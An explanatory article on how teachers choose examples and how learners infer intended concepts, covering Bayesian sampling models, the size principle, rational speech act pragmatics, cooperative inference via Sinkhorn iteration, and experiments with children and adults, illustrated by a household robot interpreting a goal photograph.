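# Choosing Examples to Teach, and Inferring What the Teacher Meant

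## Why it matters how examples were chosen

Teaching by example means conveying a concept, rule or goal by showing instances of it. A few instances nearly always fit more than one interpretation, so the learner has to infer which one the teacher meant. Cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers treat this as a probability problem. The answer depends partly on what the learner expected beforehand and partly on how the teacher chose the examples. People who teach usually choose examples that rule out wrong interpretations, and a learner who takes this into account can learn a lot from very few examples.

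Suppose the owner of a household robot gives it a photograph of a red cup on a tray and asks it to set things out like that. The photograph is a goal image, a picture of a finished task that a person gives a machine to specify what it should achieve. It doesn't show which details matter to the owner. She may want the red cup out and not mind where it stands, she may accept any cup as long as it is on the tray, or she may want that cup in that place.

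### One photograph and three readings

Each candidate for what the teacher has in mind is a hypothesis. Suppose the kitchen has four cups (red, blue, green and white) and four places to stand one (tray, shelf, table and windowsill), which makes sixteen possible scenes with a single cup out. Four of those scenes count as success if only colour matters, four if only place matters, and one if both matter.

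The robot's degree of belief in a hypothesis before it sees the photograph is the prior. Imagine that the owner's earlier requests have usually hinged on one feature, so that the robot starts at 45% for colour, 45% for place and 10% for both. The likelihood is the probability of getting this photograph if a given hypothesis were true, and the posterior is the degree of belief once the photograph is in. Bayes' rule connects the three:

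P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

Here h is a hypothesis, d is the data, and the sum runs over every hypothesis under consideration. The robot multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one. A hypothesis that does not fit the photograph, such as "blue cup on the shelf", has a likelihood of zero and is ruled out. The photograph alone does not determine the likelihoods of the three hypotheses that do fit. To assign those likelihoods, the robot needs an assumption about how the owner came to take this picture.

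Theories of learning have often ignored how examples were chosen. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, observe that neural-network models of concept learning specify how to update the weights but generally not where the data came from. Bayesian models must specify this because their formula includes the likelihood, but nearly all of them had assumed that some random process produced the data.

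### Weak and strong sampling

Under weak sampling, the teacher picks an object without regard to the concept and then labels it correctly. With n objects to choose from, each has probability 1/n whatever the concept is. In the kitchen, the owner would photograph one of the sixteen scenes at random and say truthfully whether it is what she wants. If she approves a picture of the red cup on the tray, its likelihood is 1/16 under all three hypotheses, so the factor cancels and the robot's beliefs do not change. A hundred more such pictures would not change them either. A rejected picture of a blue cup on the tray would help, because it rules out "place". But a rejection can also be weak evidence. Shafto and colleagues imagine a speaker with "cat" in mind who comes across a desk and says no, which rules out "desk", "furniture" and "object" but leaves a vast number of other concepts.

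Under strong sampling, the teacher draws at random from the things that fit the concept. A concept with |h| members gives each of them probability 1/|h|. Now the photograph has a likelihood of 1/4 if only colour matters, 1/4 if only place matters, and 1 if both do, since in that last case the owner had nothing else she could have photographed. For "both", Bayes' rule gives

(1 × 0.10) / (0.25 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.45 + 1 × 0.10) = 0.10 / 0.325 ≈ 0.31

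so one picture has tripled the robot's belief in the narrowest reading, though that reading is still slightly behind the other two. Further independent draws multiply the likelihoods. If the second and third photographs also show the red cup on the tray, the beliefs run as follows (rounded).

| What matters | Scenes that fit | Before | After one photo | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
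| Colour only | 4 | 45% | 35% | 18% | 6% |
| Place only | 4 | 45% | 35% | 18% | 6% |
| Both | 1 | 10% | 31% | 64% | 88% |

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, call this the size principle. For k independent examples that all fit a concept h, the likelihood is (1/|h|)^k, so the advantage of a small concept over a large one grows exponentially with the number of examples. The second and third photographs rule out no further concepts, but they still count as evidence. If the owner cared only about colour and photographed her red cup in random places, all three photographs would show it on the tray only once in 64 tries, which Xu and Tenenbaum would call a "suspicious coincidence". The examples must be independent, since three prints of one photograph are a single draw.

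Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if a learner gave equal priors to every possible set of objects, the size principle would always lead them to prefer the set containing only the examples seen, and they would never generalise. A prior that puts most of its weight on a few natural concepts prevents this.

### Random draws and helpful ones

Strong sampling draws examples at random from the concept, so it can still produce poor lessons. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the case of someone teaching "even numbers" with either {2, 2, 2} or {2, 18, 202}. If three numbers are drawn with replacement from the 500 even numbers up to 1,000, each sequence has the same probability, (1/500)³, or one in 125 million. But the second is a better lesson. A beginner who sees 2 three times will probably conclude that the concept is the number 2, while 18 and 202 rule out both that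 idea and "small numbers".

The better set does not rule out every wrong concept. All three of its numbers are twice an odd number, and that concept has half as many members as the even numbers, so the size principle favours it by a factor of eight. The learner's prior outweighs this, because hardly anyone expects a teacher to have "twice an odd number" in mind. A good choice of examples therefore depends on which mistakes the particular learner is liable to make.

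Pedagogical sampling means choosing examples because they will lead the learner to the right hypothesis. According to Shafto and colleagues, the process depends on both the true concept and the concepts a learner might confuse it with. An owner who cares only about colour and can show only two photographs will show the red cup in two different places. Two random draws would put it in the same place a quarter of the time, and the robot would then lean towards thinking the place was part of the task. To avoid this, the owner has to anticipate what the robot will conclude, which neither kind of random sampling requires.

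Much human behaviour falls between random sampling and deliberate teaching. In Shafto, Goodman and Frank's *Learning from others*, a newcomer to Paris looking for good coffee watches three people go into three different cafés. An obvious tourist buys a cup at the first, and probably picked it at random. Véronique, a neighbour far from home, buys a cup at the second, but she may just have been in a hurry. Madeleine, also a neighbour, buys a cup at the third, catches the newcomer's eye and nods at the coffee. All three people make the same purchase, but Madeleine's café is the best bet and the tourist's is the worst.

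In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) closely resembles Véronique's case, where someone acts for her own ends and an onlooker draws conclusions. IRL infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone who acts on it. A reward function is a rule that scores states or actions by how good they are for the task. Like other inferences of this kind, IRL needs a likelihood, and Ho and colleagues note that the usual one assumes the expert is simply doing the task, not trying to show anyone how.

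### Evidence that people attend to sampling

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the size principle by teaching people invented words. Twenty-two students at MIT and Stanford helped a puppet, Mr. Frog, who spoke a different language, pick out the objects he wanted. On some trials they saw one labeled photograph, such as a Dalmatian called a "fep", and on others they saw three. They then looked for more feps among 24 pictures: two more Dalmatians, two dogs of other breeds, four other animals, and various vegetables and vehicles. Other trials used green peppers or yellow trucks instead of Dalmatians.

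After a single example, participants extended the word to 76% of the items one level up (other dogs, if the example was a Dalmatian) and to 9% of those at the broadest level (other animals). After three examples from the same narrow class, these figures fell to 16% and 1%. When the three examples were different dogs, or the equivalent, participants extended the word to 91% of the items at the dog level but no further. When the examples were as varied as a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig, they extended it to 87% of the items in the broad category. Ruling out inconsistent hypotheses cannot alone explain the drop from 76% to 16%, because any everyday category that contains one Dalmatian also contains the others.

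Children who saw three examples also heard "fep" three times, so the repetition might have explained the earlier result. In a later experiment with 36 children aged three and four, the experimenter labelled one object three times for half of the children and three separate objects once each for the rest. The first group extended the word to 40% of items one level up. The second group did so for 6% when all three objects came from one narrow class. So the children's guesses depended on the number of objects, not the number of times they heard the word. After one example, the children also extended the word less broadly than the adults did (40% against 76%). Xu and Tenenbaum suspect that adults readily jump to "dog" out of a habit that comes with long experience of how people use words.

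Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015), in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, also found the effect in an online version of the experiment with 511 participants. It appeared whether people saw the three examples together or one after another, and even when the examples were identical. The researchers describe this as a partial failure to replicate a 2011 study by Spencer and colleagues.

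Narrowing after three examples fits strong sampling, but it could also be a fixed habit unrelated to how the examples were chosen. Xu and Tenenbaum therefore ran a further study in which two groups received essentially the same evidence. In one, the experimenter pointed to three very similar novel objects and called each a fep. In the other, she labelled only the first, then offered the child a sticker for finding two more. To be safe, the children pointed to objects much like the first, and she confirmed that they were right. Those two objects are weak evidence of how far the word extends, because the child who picked them did not know what it meant. The likelihood is therefore the same for every hypothesis that fits, as in weak sampling. Adults and preschoolers both took this into account, keeping the word to the narrow class when the teacher had chosen the examples and extending it more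 widely when the learner had.

This is the more important of the two findings, and the less secure. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, Lewis and Frank repeated the comparison in five experiments, four of them online. The pooled results again showed that learners were sensitive to who chose the examples, but the effect was smaller than in the original study.

Infants show something similar before they can talk. In 2009 Fei Xu and Stephanie Denison published an experiment with 11-month-olds, which The American Scholar's *Your Baby Is a Statistician* describes. One container held 60 red and 12 white ping-pong balls, and another held the reverse. An experimenter reached into a covered box without looking, took out five balls of one colour, and then revealed which container they had supposedly come from. Infants stared longer when it was the unlikely one, such as the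 mostly white container after she had drawn five red balls. In a second condition, the experimenter first showed that she preferred one colour, and then looked into the box as she drew. Neither container now surprised the infants. In a third, she showed the same preference but wore a blindfold, and the infants again stared longer at the unlikely container, as if they understood that she could not choose the colour she preferred without seeing the balls.

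In *Xu and Denison 2009*, an endnote to *How Emotions Are Made*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett describes the sighted condition slightly differently, saying that the infants looked longer when the experimenter drew the colour she had not preferred. In both accounts, the infants had stopped relying on the proportions in the box. However, looking time is an imprecise measure, and some later experiments with similar draws found no effect of a draw's probability on it.

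What infants do with a toy is easier to interpret. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010), in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, showed 15-month-olds a see-through box of blue and yellow balls. The experimenter took out blue balls, squeezed each one to make it squeak, then gave the child a yellow ball. A child who thinks that yellow balls squeak too should squeeze it. The model compares two hypotheses, "all the balls squeak" and "only the blue ones do", and allows the learner to be unsure how the experimenter was sampling:

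L = βᵏ / (α + (1 − α)βᵏ)

An experimenter draws k blue balls from a box in which a share β of the balls are blue. The learner assigns prior probability α to her picking only from the squeaky balls, rather than at random from the whole box. If every ball squeaks, the probability of drawing k blue balls is βᵏ either way. If only blue balls squeak, the probability is 1 when she picks only squeaky balls and βᵏ when she picks at random. With α at one half and a box that is a quarter blue, the likelihood ratio L in favour of "all squeak" over "only blue squeak" is 0.40 after one blue ball and 0.03 after three.

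The infants behaved much as the formula predicts. When three blue balls came out of the mostly yellow box, 33% of them squeezed the yellow ball, compared with 80% when the box was mostly blue. When only one blue ball came out of the mostly yellow box, 82% squeezed. In another condition, the experimenter turned that box upside down and shook three blue balls out. She could not have been choosing, so α is zero and L rises to 1, and 76% of the infants squeezed. The groups had only about fifteen infants each, but across all eight conditions the average number of squeezes correlated at 0.97 with the model that leaves the sampling process open. It correlated at 0.92 with a model that assumes strong sampling, and not at all with one that assumes weak sampling.

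Gweon and colleagues note that an infant might also suppose that the experimenter was teaching her which balls squeak. They add that in their experiment, pedagogical sampling leads to the same qualitative predictions as the simpler account, so counting squeezes cannot distinguish the two accounts.

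## How a teacher chooses and a learner reasons back

Weak and strong sampling each come with a ready-made likelihood. Pedagogical sampling does not, because a helpful owner picks her photograph according to what the robot will conclude from it, and the robot's conclusion depends on how it thinks she picked. Shafto and colleagues express this circle as two equations:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

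P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by a total again turns the right-hand sides into probabilities, and in the teacher's equation that total is a sum over all the examples she could show. A teacher with hypothesis h in mind favours examples that would lead the learner to believe h. The learner applies Bayes' rule, where the likelihood is the probability that a teacher with h in mind would choose the example shown.

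The exponent α measures how strongly the teacher prefers better examples. At α = 0 she picks at random among the examples that fit her hypothesis, which is strong sampling if she can show only positive examples. At α = 1 she shows each example in proportion to how strongly the learner would then believe her hypothesis, so she shows an example twice as often if it would make the learner twice as confident. As α approaches infinity, she shows only the best example, or picks evenly among those tied for best. Shafto and colleagues kept α at 1 for all their results.

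### The red cup on the tray

Suppose the owner can choose from only three photographs: the red cup on the tray, the blue cup on the tray, and the red cup on the shelf. The robot considers the hypotheses "red", "on the tray" and "both", this time with equal priors, and α is 1.

The calculation usually starts with a literal learner, who does not assume that anyone chose the examples in order to teach. A photograph of the red cup on the tray fits all three hypotheses, so a literal robot gives each a probability of 1/3. The blue cup on the tray fits only "on the tray", and the red cup on the shelf fits only "red", so either of those photographs would leave the robot with one hypothesis.

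A pedagogic teacher chooses her example based on what a literal learner would conclude from it. If the owner cares only about place, the red cup on the tray would leave the robot 1/3 sure of the right answer, and the blue cup would leave it completely sure. She chooses each photograph in proportion to how sure it would leave the robot, so she sends the blue cup three times in four. Likewise, an owner who cares only about colour sends the red cup on the shelf three times in four. An owner who cares about both always sends the red cup on the tray, because it is the only photograph that fits.

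A pragmatic learner assumes that the teacher is pedagogic and reasons back from her choice. For this robot, the red cup on the tray has a likelihood of 1/4 under "red", 1/4 under "on the tray" and 1 under "both". Dividing each likelihood by their total of 3/2 gives the robot's beliefs in the three hypotheses, which are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Under strong sampling, the likelihoods would be 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and the robot's belief in "both" would rise only to 1/2.

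The owner may realise that the robot reasons this way and choose her photograph accordingly, and the robot may then take that into account. Each round repeats the same two steps.

| Rounds of reasoning about the teacher | Chance of this photo if she wants "red" | If she wants "on the tray" | If she wants "both" | Robot's belief in "both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (literal learner) | – | – | – | 1/3 (33%) |
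| One | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 2/3 (67%) |
| Two | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1 | 7/9 (78%) |
| Three | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1 | 5/6 (83%) |
| Ten | 1/31 | 1/31 | 1 | 31/33 (94%) |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (100%) |

After n rounds, the belief in "both" is (3n + 1)/(3n + 3). It tends to 1 slowly, taking 66 rounds to pass 99%.

The robot's inference depends on the choice set, meaning all the examples the teacher could have given instead. If the owner had cared only about place, she would usually have sent the photograph of the blue cup. Suppose that she owns no blue cup and the robot knows it. An owner who cares only about place then has to send the photograph of the red cup on the tray, just like an owner who wants both. After one round the robot gives "on the tray" and "both" a probability of 4/9 each and "red" 1/9, and further rounds of reasoning won't make either of the first two more likely than the other.

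The value of α matters most when the robot reasons for only about one round. After one round, the robot's belief in "both" is 50% at α = 0, the same as under strong sampling. It is 67% at α = 1, 83% at α = 2 and 98% at α = 4. If the teacher always sends the best photograph, the robot is certain after one round.

Shafto and colleagues solve their equations by repeating the two steps until the probabilities reach a fixed point, meaning they stop changing. They do not claim that people go through all these rounds in their heads. Their model describes the result of the reasoning, which people might reach without explicit recursion.

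### The same idea in models of language

Researchers use nearly the same equations to explain how people understand more than a sentence literally means. In the rational speech act (RSA) model, speaker and listener reason about each other in alternating steps of Bayesian inference. The model builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners expect speakers to be cooperative. Goodman and Frank illustrate it in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* with three faces: one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses, and one with neither. A speaker who could have mentioned either item says "my friend has glasses". Most people take her to mean the face with only glasses, because she would have mentioned the hat if she meant the face with both.

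The model has three parts:

Literal listener: P_Lit(w | u) ∝ P(w) if utterance u is true of w, and 0 otherwise

Speaker: P_S(u | w) ∝ exp(α × [log P_Lit(w | u) − cost(u)])

Pragmatic listener: P_L(w | u) ∝ P_S(u | w) × P(w)

Here w is the state of the world that the speaker wants to convey, and cost(u) is the effort of producing the utterance. Suppose α is 1, the priors are equal and utterances have no cost. A literal listener who hears "glasses" gives equal probability to the two faces with glasses. A speaker who means the one that also has a hat says "hat" two times in three, so a pragmatic listener who hears "glasses" is 75% sure that the speaker means the face with glasses but no hat.

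Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, shows how a listener gets from "some" to "not all". Alex had four cookies and is equally likely to have eaten any number from zero to four. "Alex ate some of the cookies" is literally true of one, two, three or four, so a literal listener assigns a 25% probability to four. A speaker who knew that Alex had eaten all four would say "all" 80% of the time and "some" 20%. A listener who allows for this assigns four a probability of only about 6%.

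When the cost term for utterances is zero, the speaker's formula reduces to P_Lit(w | u)^α, because exp(α log x) equals x^α. This is the teacher's equation with a literal learner, and the pragmatic listener's formula is the learner's equation. So the one-round row of the cup table is exactly what an RSA model would give with photographs in place of utterances. *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications* (Vaduguru, Ellis and Pu, 2022) makes this substitution for software that writes programs from a user's examples. Its speaker picks examples one at a time, taking into account those already given, whereas Shafto and colleagues treat a pair of examples as a single choice.

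The models differ in how many steps of reasoning they include. Goodman and Frank stop at a speaker who imagines a literal listener, which avoids an infinite regress and brings the ordinary meanings of words into the model. Degen notes that modellers usually treat the literal listener as a device, without supposing that such listeners exist. Shafto and colleagues continue to a fixed point, where further steps change nothing. In the cup example, the first approach gives 67% and the second gives certainty. Goodman and Frank find mixed evidence that people reason beyond the minimum number of steps, and Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, found that the RSA model matched one set of listeners' answers best after a single round.

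RSA also includes a cost term, which the teaching equations leave out. Suppose the blue cup is at the back of a cupboard, and the trouble of fetching it cuts the weight of its photograph to a third (a cost of log 3, or about 1.1). An owner who cares only about place now sends that photograph half the time instead of three-quarters. One round of reasoning then takes the robot's belief in "on the tray" to 29%, up from 17% without the cost, and its belief in "both" to 57%. A robot that ignores the cost will treat the absence of the blue cup as stronger evidence than it is.

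Shafto and colleagues add that teaching examples carry meaning by themselves, whereas words are arbitrary signs whose meanings people have to learn or negotiate. They also think of teaching as conveying general truths, while models of language use mostly deal with particulars, such as which face belongs to a friend.

### More than one solution

The two equations can have several solutions. For example, the owner might want either "red" or "on the tray" and have two photographs of the red cup on the tray, one taken from the left and one from the right. Both pictures fit both wishes, but she and the robot could still use them as a code, with the left-hand view for colour and the right-hand view for place. If the robot expects this code, the owner does best to follow it, and if she follows it, the robot is right to expect it. The reverse code is also a solution. Using no code is a solution too,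 because a robot that treats the two views alike gives her no reason to prefer either, and her random choice then gives the robot no information. At α = 1, every code in between is also a solution, such as one in which the left-hand view means colour 60% of the time.

The equations give no reason to prefer any of these, and would even permit a code in which the blue cup on the tray stands for "red". Shafto and colleagues choose among them by specifying how the teacher would pick examples before any reasoning begins. They start from weak sampling where negative examples are possible and from strong sampling where they are not. Starting from a literal robot does the same in the cup example. A photograph that does not fit a hypothesis starts with a probability of zero, and multiplying and dividing leave it at zero, so the blue cup can never come to mean "red". With the two camera angles, a literal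 robot starts at 50:50 and stays there.

If the starting point does favour one reading, α determines whether that preference grows, stays the same or fades. A robot that begins 60% inclined to read the left-hand view as colour and the right-hand view as place stays at 60% when α = 1. At α = 2, successive rounds take it to 69%, 84% and 96%, so a slight preference becomes a code. At α = 0.5, they take it to 55%, 53% and 51%. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved the general result for RSA models with equal priors, no costs, as many utterances as meanings, and no utterance completely ruled out for any meaning. The best solution under their measure is for the speaker to choose utterances at random when α is below 1, and to use a perfect code when it is above 1.

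Their measure is not success in communication. They showed that each step of the recursion raises, or at least does not lower, the quantity

G = H(U | M) + α × E[V]

where E[V] is the speaker's expected utility and H(U | M) is the entropy of her choices, a measure of how random they are for a given meaning. Entropy enters because careful selection takes effort, and α determines how much the speaker will put in. Other researchers had conjectured that more rounds of reasoning would always improve communication. The camera angles at α = 0.5 are a counterexample, because each round leaves the two sides understanding each other less well. Nor does the process always reach the highest value of G. It can settle at a solution that small changes cannot improve even though a better one exists.

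When some photographs are incompatible with some hypotheses, as in the cup example, there is a limit to how random the choices can become. At α = 0.5, the robot's belief in "both" still rises from 33%, but it levels off at about 62%.

### Balancing rows and columns

For equal priors and α = 1, the procedure is arithmetic on a table with a row for each photograph and a column for each hypothesis. Each cell contains 1 if the photograph fits the hypothesis and 0 if it does not.

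| Photograph | "Red" | "On the tray" | "Both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cup on the tray | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue cup on the tray | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cup on the shelf | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the literal learner's beliefs. Dividing each column of the result by its total gives the teacher's choices, dividing the rows again gives the pragmatic learner's beliefs, and so on. Mathematicians call this Sinkhorn iteration and had studied it for decades before Yang, Yu and colleagues connected it with teaching in *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (2017). This let them use existing theorems about when the process settles and what it settles to.

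The cooperative index measures success as the average probability that the learner arrives at the hypothesis the teacher had in mind. It can be calculated for any pairing of teacher and learner. In the cup example, if the owner picks at random among the photographs that fit and the robot is literal, they succeed 56% of the time. If she chooses pedagogically at α = 1 and the robot remains literal, they succeed 67% of the time. If the robot also reasons back for one round, the figure is 75%, and in the limit it is 100%.

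Yang and colleagues proved that, for a table with as many examples as hypotheses, the index reaches 1, meaning perfect communication, if and only if there is exactly one way to pair every example with a different hypothesis that it fits. The cup table meets this condition because the blue cup can only go with "on the tray" and the red cup on the shelf can only go with "red", which leaves the red cup on the tray for "both". The two camera angles do not, because either view could go with either wish.

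The condition requires zeros in the table, but with noisy data there are often none. Yang and colleagues tried three assumptions about measurement error in a problem where the learner must decide whether points lie along a straight line or a curve. They could find a setting that gave perfect communication, however faint the curve, only when the errors had a strict maximum size. With a normal distribution, even very large errors are possible, though unlikely, so no data set completely rules out either shape.

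Most real problems have unequal numbers of hypotheses and examples. In *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018) proved that the iteration converges for tables of any shape, provided that every example fits at least one hypothesis and every hypothesis fits at least one example. For square tables, they also worked out which solution a given starting table leads to. With two examples and two hypotheses, the solution depends on the cross ratio, which is the product of the entries on one diagonal divided by the product of the other two. The iteration only rescales rows and columns, which leaves the cross ratio unchanged. The 60% camera code has a cross ratio of (0.6 × 0.6)/(0.4 × 0.4), or 2.25. A starting table with 9 and 4 in the top row and 1 and 1 in the bottom row also has a cross ratio of 2.25, so it leads to the same code.

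A later paper by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, treats the problem as one of optimal transport. This branch of mathematics goes back to Gaspard Monge's question of how to move a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. In place of earth, the teacher moves probability from hypotheses to examples. The best plan P minimises

Σ C(d, h) P(d, h) − (1/λ) H(P)

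Here P(d, h) is how often the teacher has h in mind and shows d, and H(P) is the entropy of the plan. The cost C(d, h) is the negative logarithm of the learner's belief in h after seeing d, plus any cost of showing d, so a misleading example has a high cost. The parameter λ works much like α, except that it applies once, to the starting table, while α applies at every round. The two are equivalent when both equal 1, and Sinkhorn iteration finds the best plan.

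The plan must match both how often each hypothesis comes up and how often the teacher uses each example. With equal priors, each wish accounts for a third of the owner's requests. If she has no prior preference among the photographs, she also uses each of them a third of the time. She can only convey the wish for "both" with the photograph of the red cup on the tray, so that wish takes up the photograph's entire third. She therefore never uses that photograph for another wish, and the robot can be certain what she means when it sees it.

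This framework unifies many earlier models, which Wang and colleagues classify by how long they iterate and how strongly they favour the best option. The teaching model of Shafto and colleagues runs to convergence, while RSA and machine teaching stop after a step or two. In machine teaching, an algorithm picks the best training data for a learner that does not reason about the choice. This succeeds 78% of the time in the cup example, because the literal robot still has to guess when the owner wants both.

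Stopping the iteration early can give a much lower index. Wang and colleagues simulated statements such as "two of the apples are red" about a table with three apples on it. If "two" literally means "at least two", the full iteration narrows it to "exactly two" and gives an index of 1, while a single step gives 0.5.

*Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) extends these results from a single exchange to lessons with several examples. After each example, the learner updates its beliefs, and both sides rebalance the table starting from those beliefs before the teacher chooses again.

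### When the two sides start from different beliefs

All these calculations assume that teacher and learner share the same hypotheses, priors and view of which examples fit which hypotheses, and that each knows that the other shares them. Wang and colleagues concede that no two agents are likely to match exactly.

In the cup example, the result can depend heavily on the assumption that the owner uses each photograph equally often. Suppose that owner and robot share priors of 45% for "red", 45% for "on the tray" and 10% for "both". When the robot is shown the red cup on the tray, one round of reasoning raises its belief in "both" from 10% to 26%, but further rounds raise it only to 30%. The owner wants "both" in a tenth of requests but has to show this photograph in a third of them, so it is mostly used for the other two wishes. A real owner has no reason to use the photographs equally. Reserving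 this one for "both" would also solve the equations and would prevent any misunderstanding, but the iteration doesn't reach that solution when it starts from a literal robot.

Now suppose the robot keeps the same priors but knows the owner believes it started with equal ones. If she has reasoned to the limit, she will send the photograph of the red cup on the tray only when she wants both, so the robot can be certain that she does. The robot would therefore be either 30% sure or completely sure after seeing this photograph, depending on which priors it thinks the owner attributes to it.

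Small differences do less harm. Wang and colleagues proved that the solution changes continuously with the priors and the table, so two sides with nearly the same beliefs arrive at nearly the same strategy. If owner and robot share a prior of 33% for "both" instead of exactly a third, the limit falls only from 100% to 99%. In simulations with tables of 100 examples and 100 hypotheses, the researchers altered 3% of the entries for one side only, and communication suffered less when both sides carried the iteration to the end than when they stopped after one step. The researchers also derived a formula that lets an agent approximately correct its strategy when it discovers a mismatch, without repeating the whole calculation.

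Shafto and colleagues have their own reply, which is why they include the exponent α. Always choosing the best example is ideal if the teacher knows exactly how the learner thinks, but if she is slightly wrong, the example she thinks best may be a poor one. They therefore prefer "soft" maximisation, with a moderate α, in which she also gives some weight to other good examples.

This protects against misunderstandings when the two sides start from slightly different assumptions. In the example of the two camera angles, suppose the robot leans 51 to 49 towards reading the left-hand view as colour, and the owner believes it leans 51 to 49 the other way. At α = 1 both sides nearly ignore the lean and succeed about half the time, as they would by guessing. If both always choose the likelier option, they misunderstand each other every time. Wang and colleagues proved that strategies can become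 completely mismatched in this way as λ grows. In their simulations with 50 examples and 50 hypotheses, a given mismatch did more harm as λ increased.

Soft maximisation gives less protection when the learner carries the reasoning to its limit. At α = 1 each round is soft, but in the cup example with equal priors, repeated rounds converge on a teacher who sends the ambiguous photograph only if she cares about both place and colour. A real owner who cares only about place and thinks just one round ahead will send it a quarter of the time. When she does, a robot that has reasoned to the limit will be wrongly certain that she also cares about colour. The robustness proofs do not cover this case, since they apply only when both sides carry the iteration equally far. They also cover changes to the numbers in the table but not to the list of hypotheses, so they offer no guarantee if the owner wants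 something the robot has never considered.

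## Whether people choose and read examples as the model says

Shafto and colleagues tested their equations with "teaching games", in which people choose examples to help someone learn a concept, or try to infer a concept from examples. Participants never meet a partner, so they cannot adjust to how the other person is doing. The researchers ran three games, each with a different kind of concept, because according to the equations, the best examples differ between the three kinds.

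### Rectangles, lines and switches

In the rectangle game, the teacher has a particular rectangle on a board in mind, and each example is a point labeled as inside or outside it. A learner would need six well-placed points, two inside and four outside, to be certain of the rectangle. A teacher who can give only two must rely on the learner to consider how she chose them. If both points are inside, the model predicts that she will put them in opposite corners, because a learner who expects this will draw the tightest rectangle around them. A point outside should lie close to the edge, where it rules out larger rectangles.

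The players were 73 students at the University of Louisville. Eighteen of them taught first, choosing two points for each of 30 rectangles, and then played as learners. Another 26 were learners only, and believed that a teacher had chosen their points. The other 29 had no teacher. They picked two points themselves and found out whether each was inside the rectangle.

The teachers chose much as the model predicts. Because the corners take up less than half of a rectangle, the researchers compared the number of points per unit of area in each part. On this measure the corners had a share of .87, against .13 for the rest of the rectangle. Points outside the rectangle clustered near its edge, with shares of .97 for the nearest zone, .03 for the middle zone and 0 for the farthest. Random clicking would have given every zone an equal share.

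Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles that fitted these habits. They tended to place the corners at two inside points, and to draw the edge close to outside points. Learners with no teacher did neither. The fit was weaker when one point was inside and the other outside, as in 24 of the 36 trials. In those trials, learners who believed they had a teacher and had taught first themselves still tended to put the inside point in a corner. Those who had not taught tended to keep it away from the corners, as learners without a teacher did.

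The learners' results are harder to interpret than the teachers'. People without a teacher picked their own points, so the two groups of learners differed in the points they saw as well as in their beliefs about who chose them. Shafto and colleagues also acknowledge that strong sampling predicts a fairly tight rectangle around two inside points, though not as tight as their own model predicts.

A game about line lengths avoids both problems. The researchers laid out 27 cards with lines from 8 to 22 mm long, most near the middle of that range. They asked 28 students at Berkeley to choose three cards that would teach someone what lengths to expect. The model predicts one short, one medium and one long line, which mark the centre and both ends of the range. Nearly half of the students chose such a set, counting the six shortest lines as short and the six longest as long. Three cards drawn at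 random would form such a set only 18% of the time.

The researchers then showed three cards to each of 84 other people, who rated how likely new lines were to be widgets. Some saw cards that a teacher had picked and others saw random ones. Regardless of the cards' actual source, the researchers told some people that a teacher had picked them and others that they were random. People who believed a teacher had picked the cards accepted a narrower range of lengths. This makes sense, because a teacher would have included the extremes, while a random draw could easily miss them. Strong sampling predicts no such difference, since all the cards were genuine widgets whatever people were told.

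The last game was about cause and effect among three features, A, B and C. In a chain, A switches on B, which switches on C. With a common cause, A switches on both B and C. With a common effect, A and B can each switch on C. Any link may occasionally fail. The teacher knows the structure and demonstrates it twice, each time switching on one feature, which can be the same or different the second time.

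For a chain, the best choice is A and then B, because A sets off everything and B sets off only C. For a common effect, A and B are again the best pair. No pair fully identifies a common cause, and the model predicts that teachers will most often switch on A twice. The choices of 30 Louisville students correlated with the model's predictions at .94 for the chain, .96 for the common effect and .97 for the common cause, though each correlation is based on only six possible pairs.

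If a teacher switches on A twice and everything comes on both times, the system could be a chain or a common cause. But a teacher with a chain in mind would have switched on B the second time, so the learner should favour the common cause. Learners did so more strongly than people who thought the demonstrations came from someone still trying to understand the system, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance among learners who had not taught first. The model also predicts that learners will infer a common cause from two choices of A when the events are surprising, such as when A sets off everything the first time but not the second. Only people who had taught first drew that conclusion.

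| What the model predicts about learners | Taught first | Had a teacher but did not teach | No teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| They put two inside points in corners | Yes | Yes | No |
| They put an inside point in a corner when the other point is outside | Yes | No | No |
| They draw the edge near outside points | Yes | Yes | No |
| They favour a common cause in two ambiguous scenarios | Yes | Yes | In one of the two |
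| They identify the teacher's structure in two surprising scenarios | Yes | No | No |

Shafto and colleagues suggest that reasoning about a teacher from scratch is very demanding. People who have just taught may remember which examples suit which concepts, and use this when they learn.

### Teaching richer concepts

In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) asked 39 online workers to teach regular expressions, the rules that programmers use to describe patterns of text. Most had no experience with them, so the workers saw the rules in plain English, such as "the string must end in s". They made up as many example strings as they liked and labelled each as a match or a non-match. They mislabelled 6.6% of the strings.

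The non-matches were usually almost matches. For a rule that required exactly five digits, one teacher gave 12345 as a match and 1234A as a non-match. Teachers tended to put related strings next to each other and to start with a match. Most learning algorithms cannot use these patterns because they assume that examples are independent random draws.

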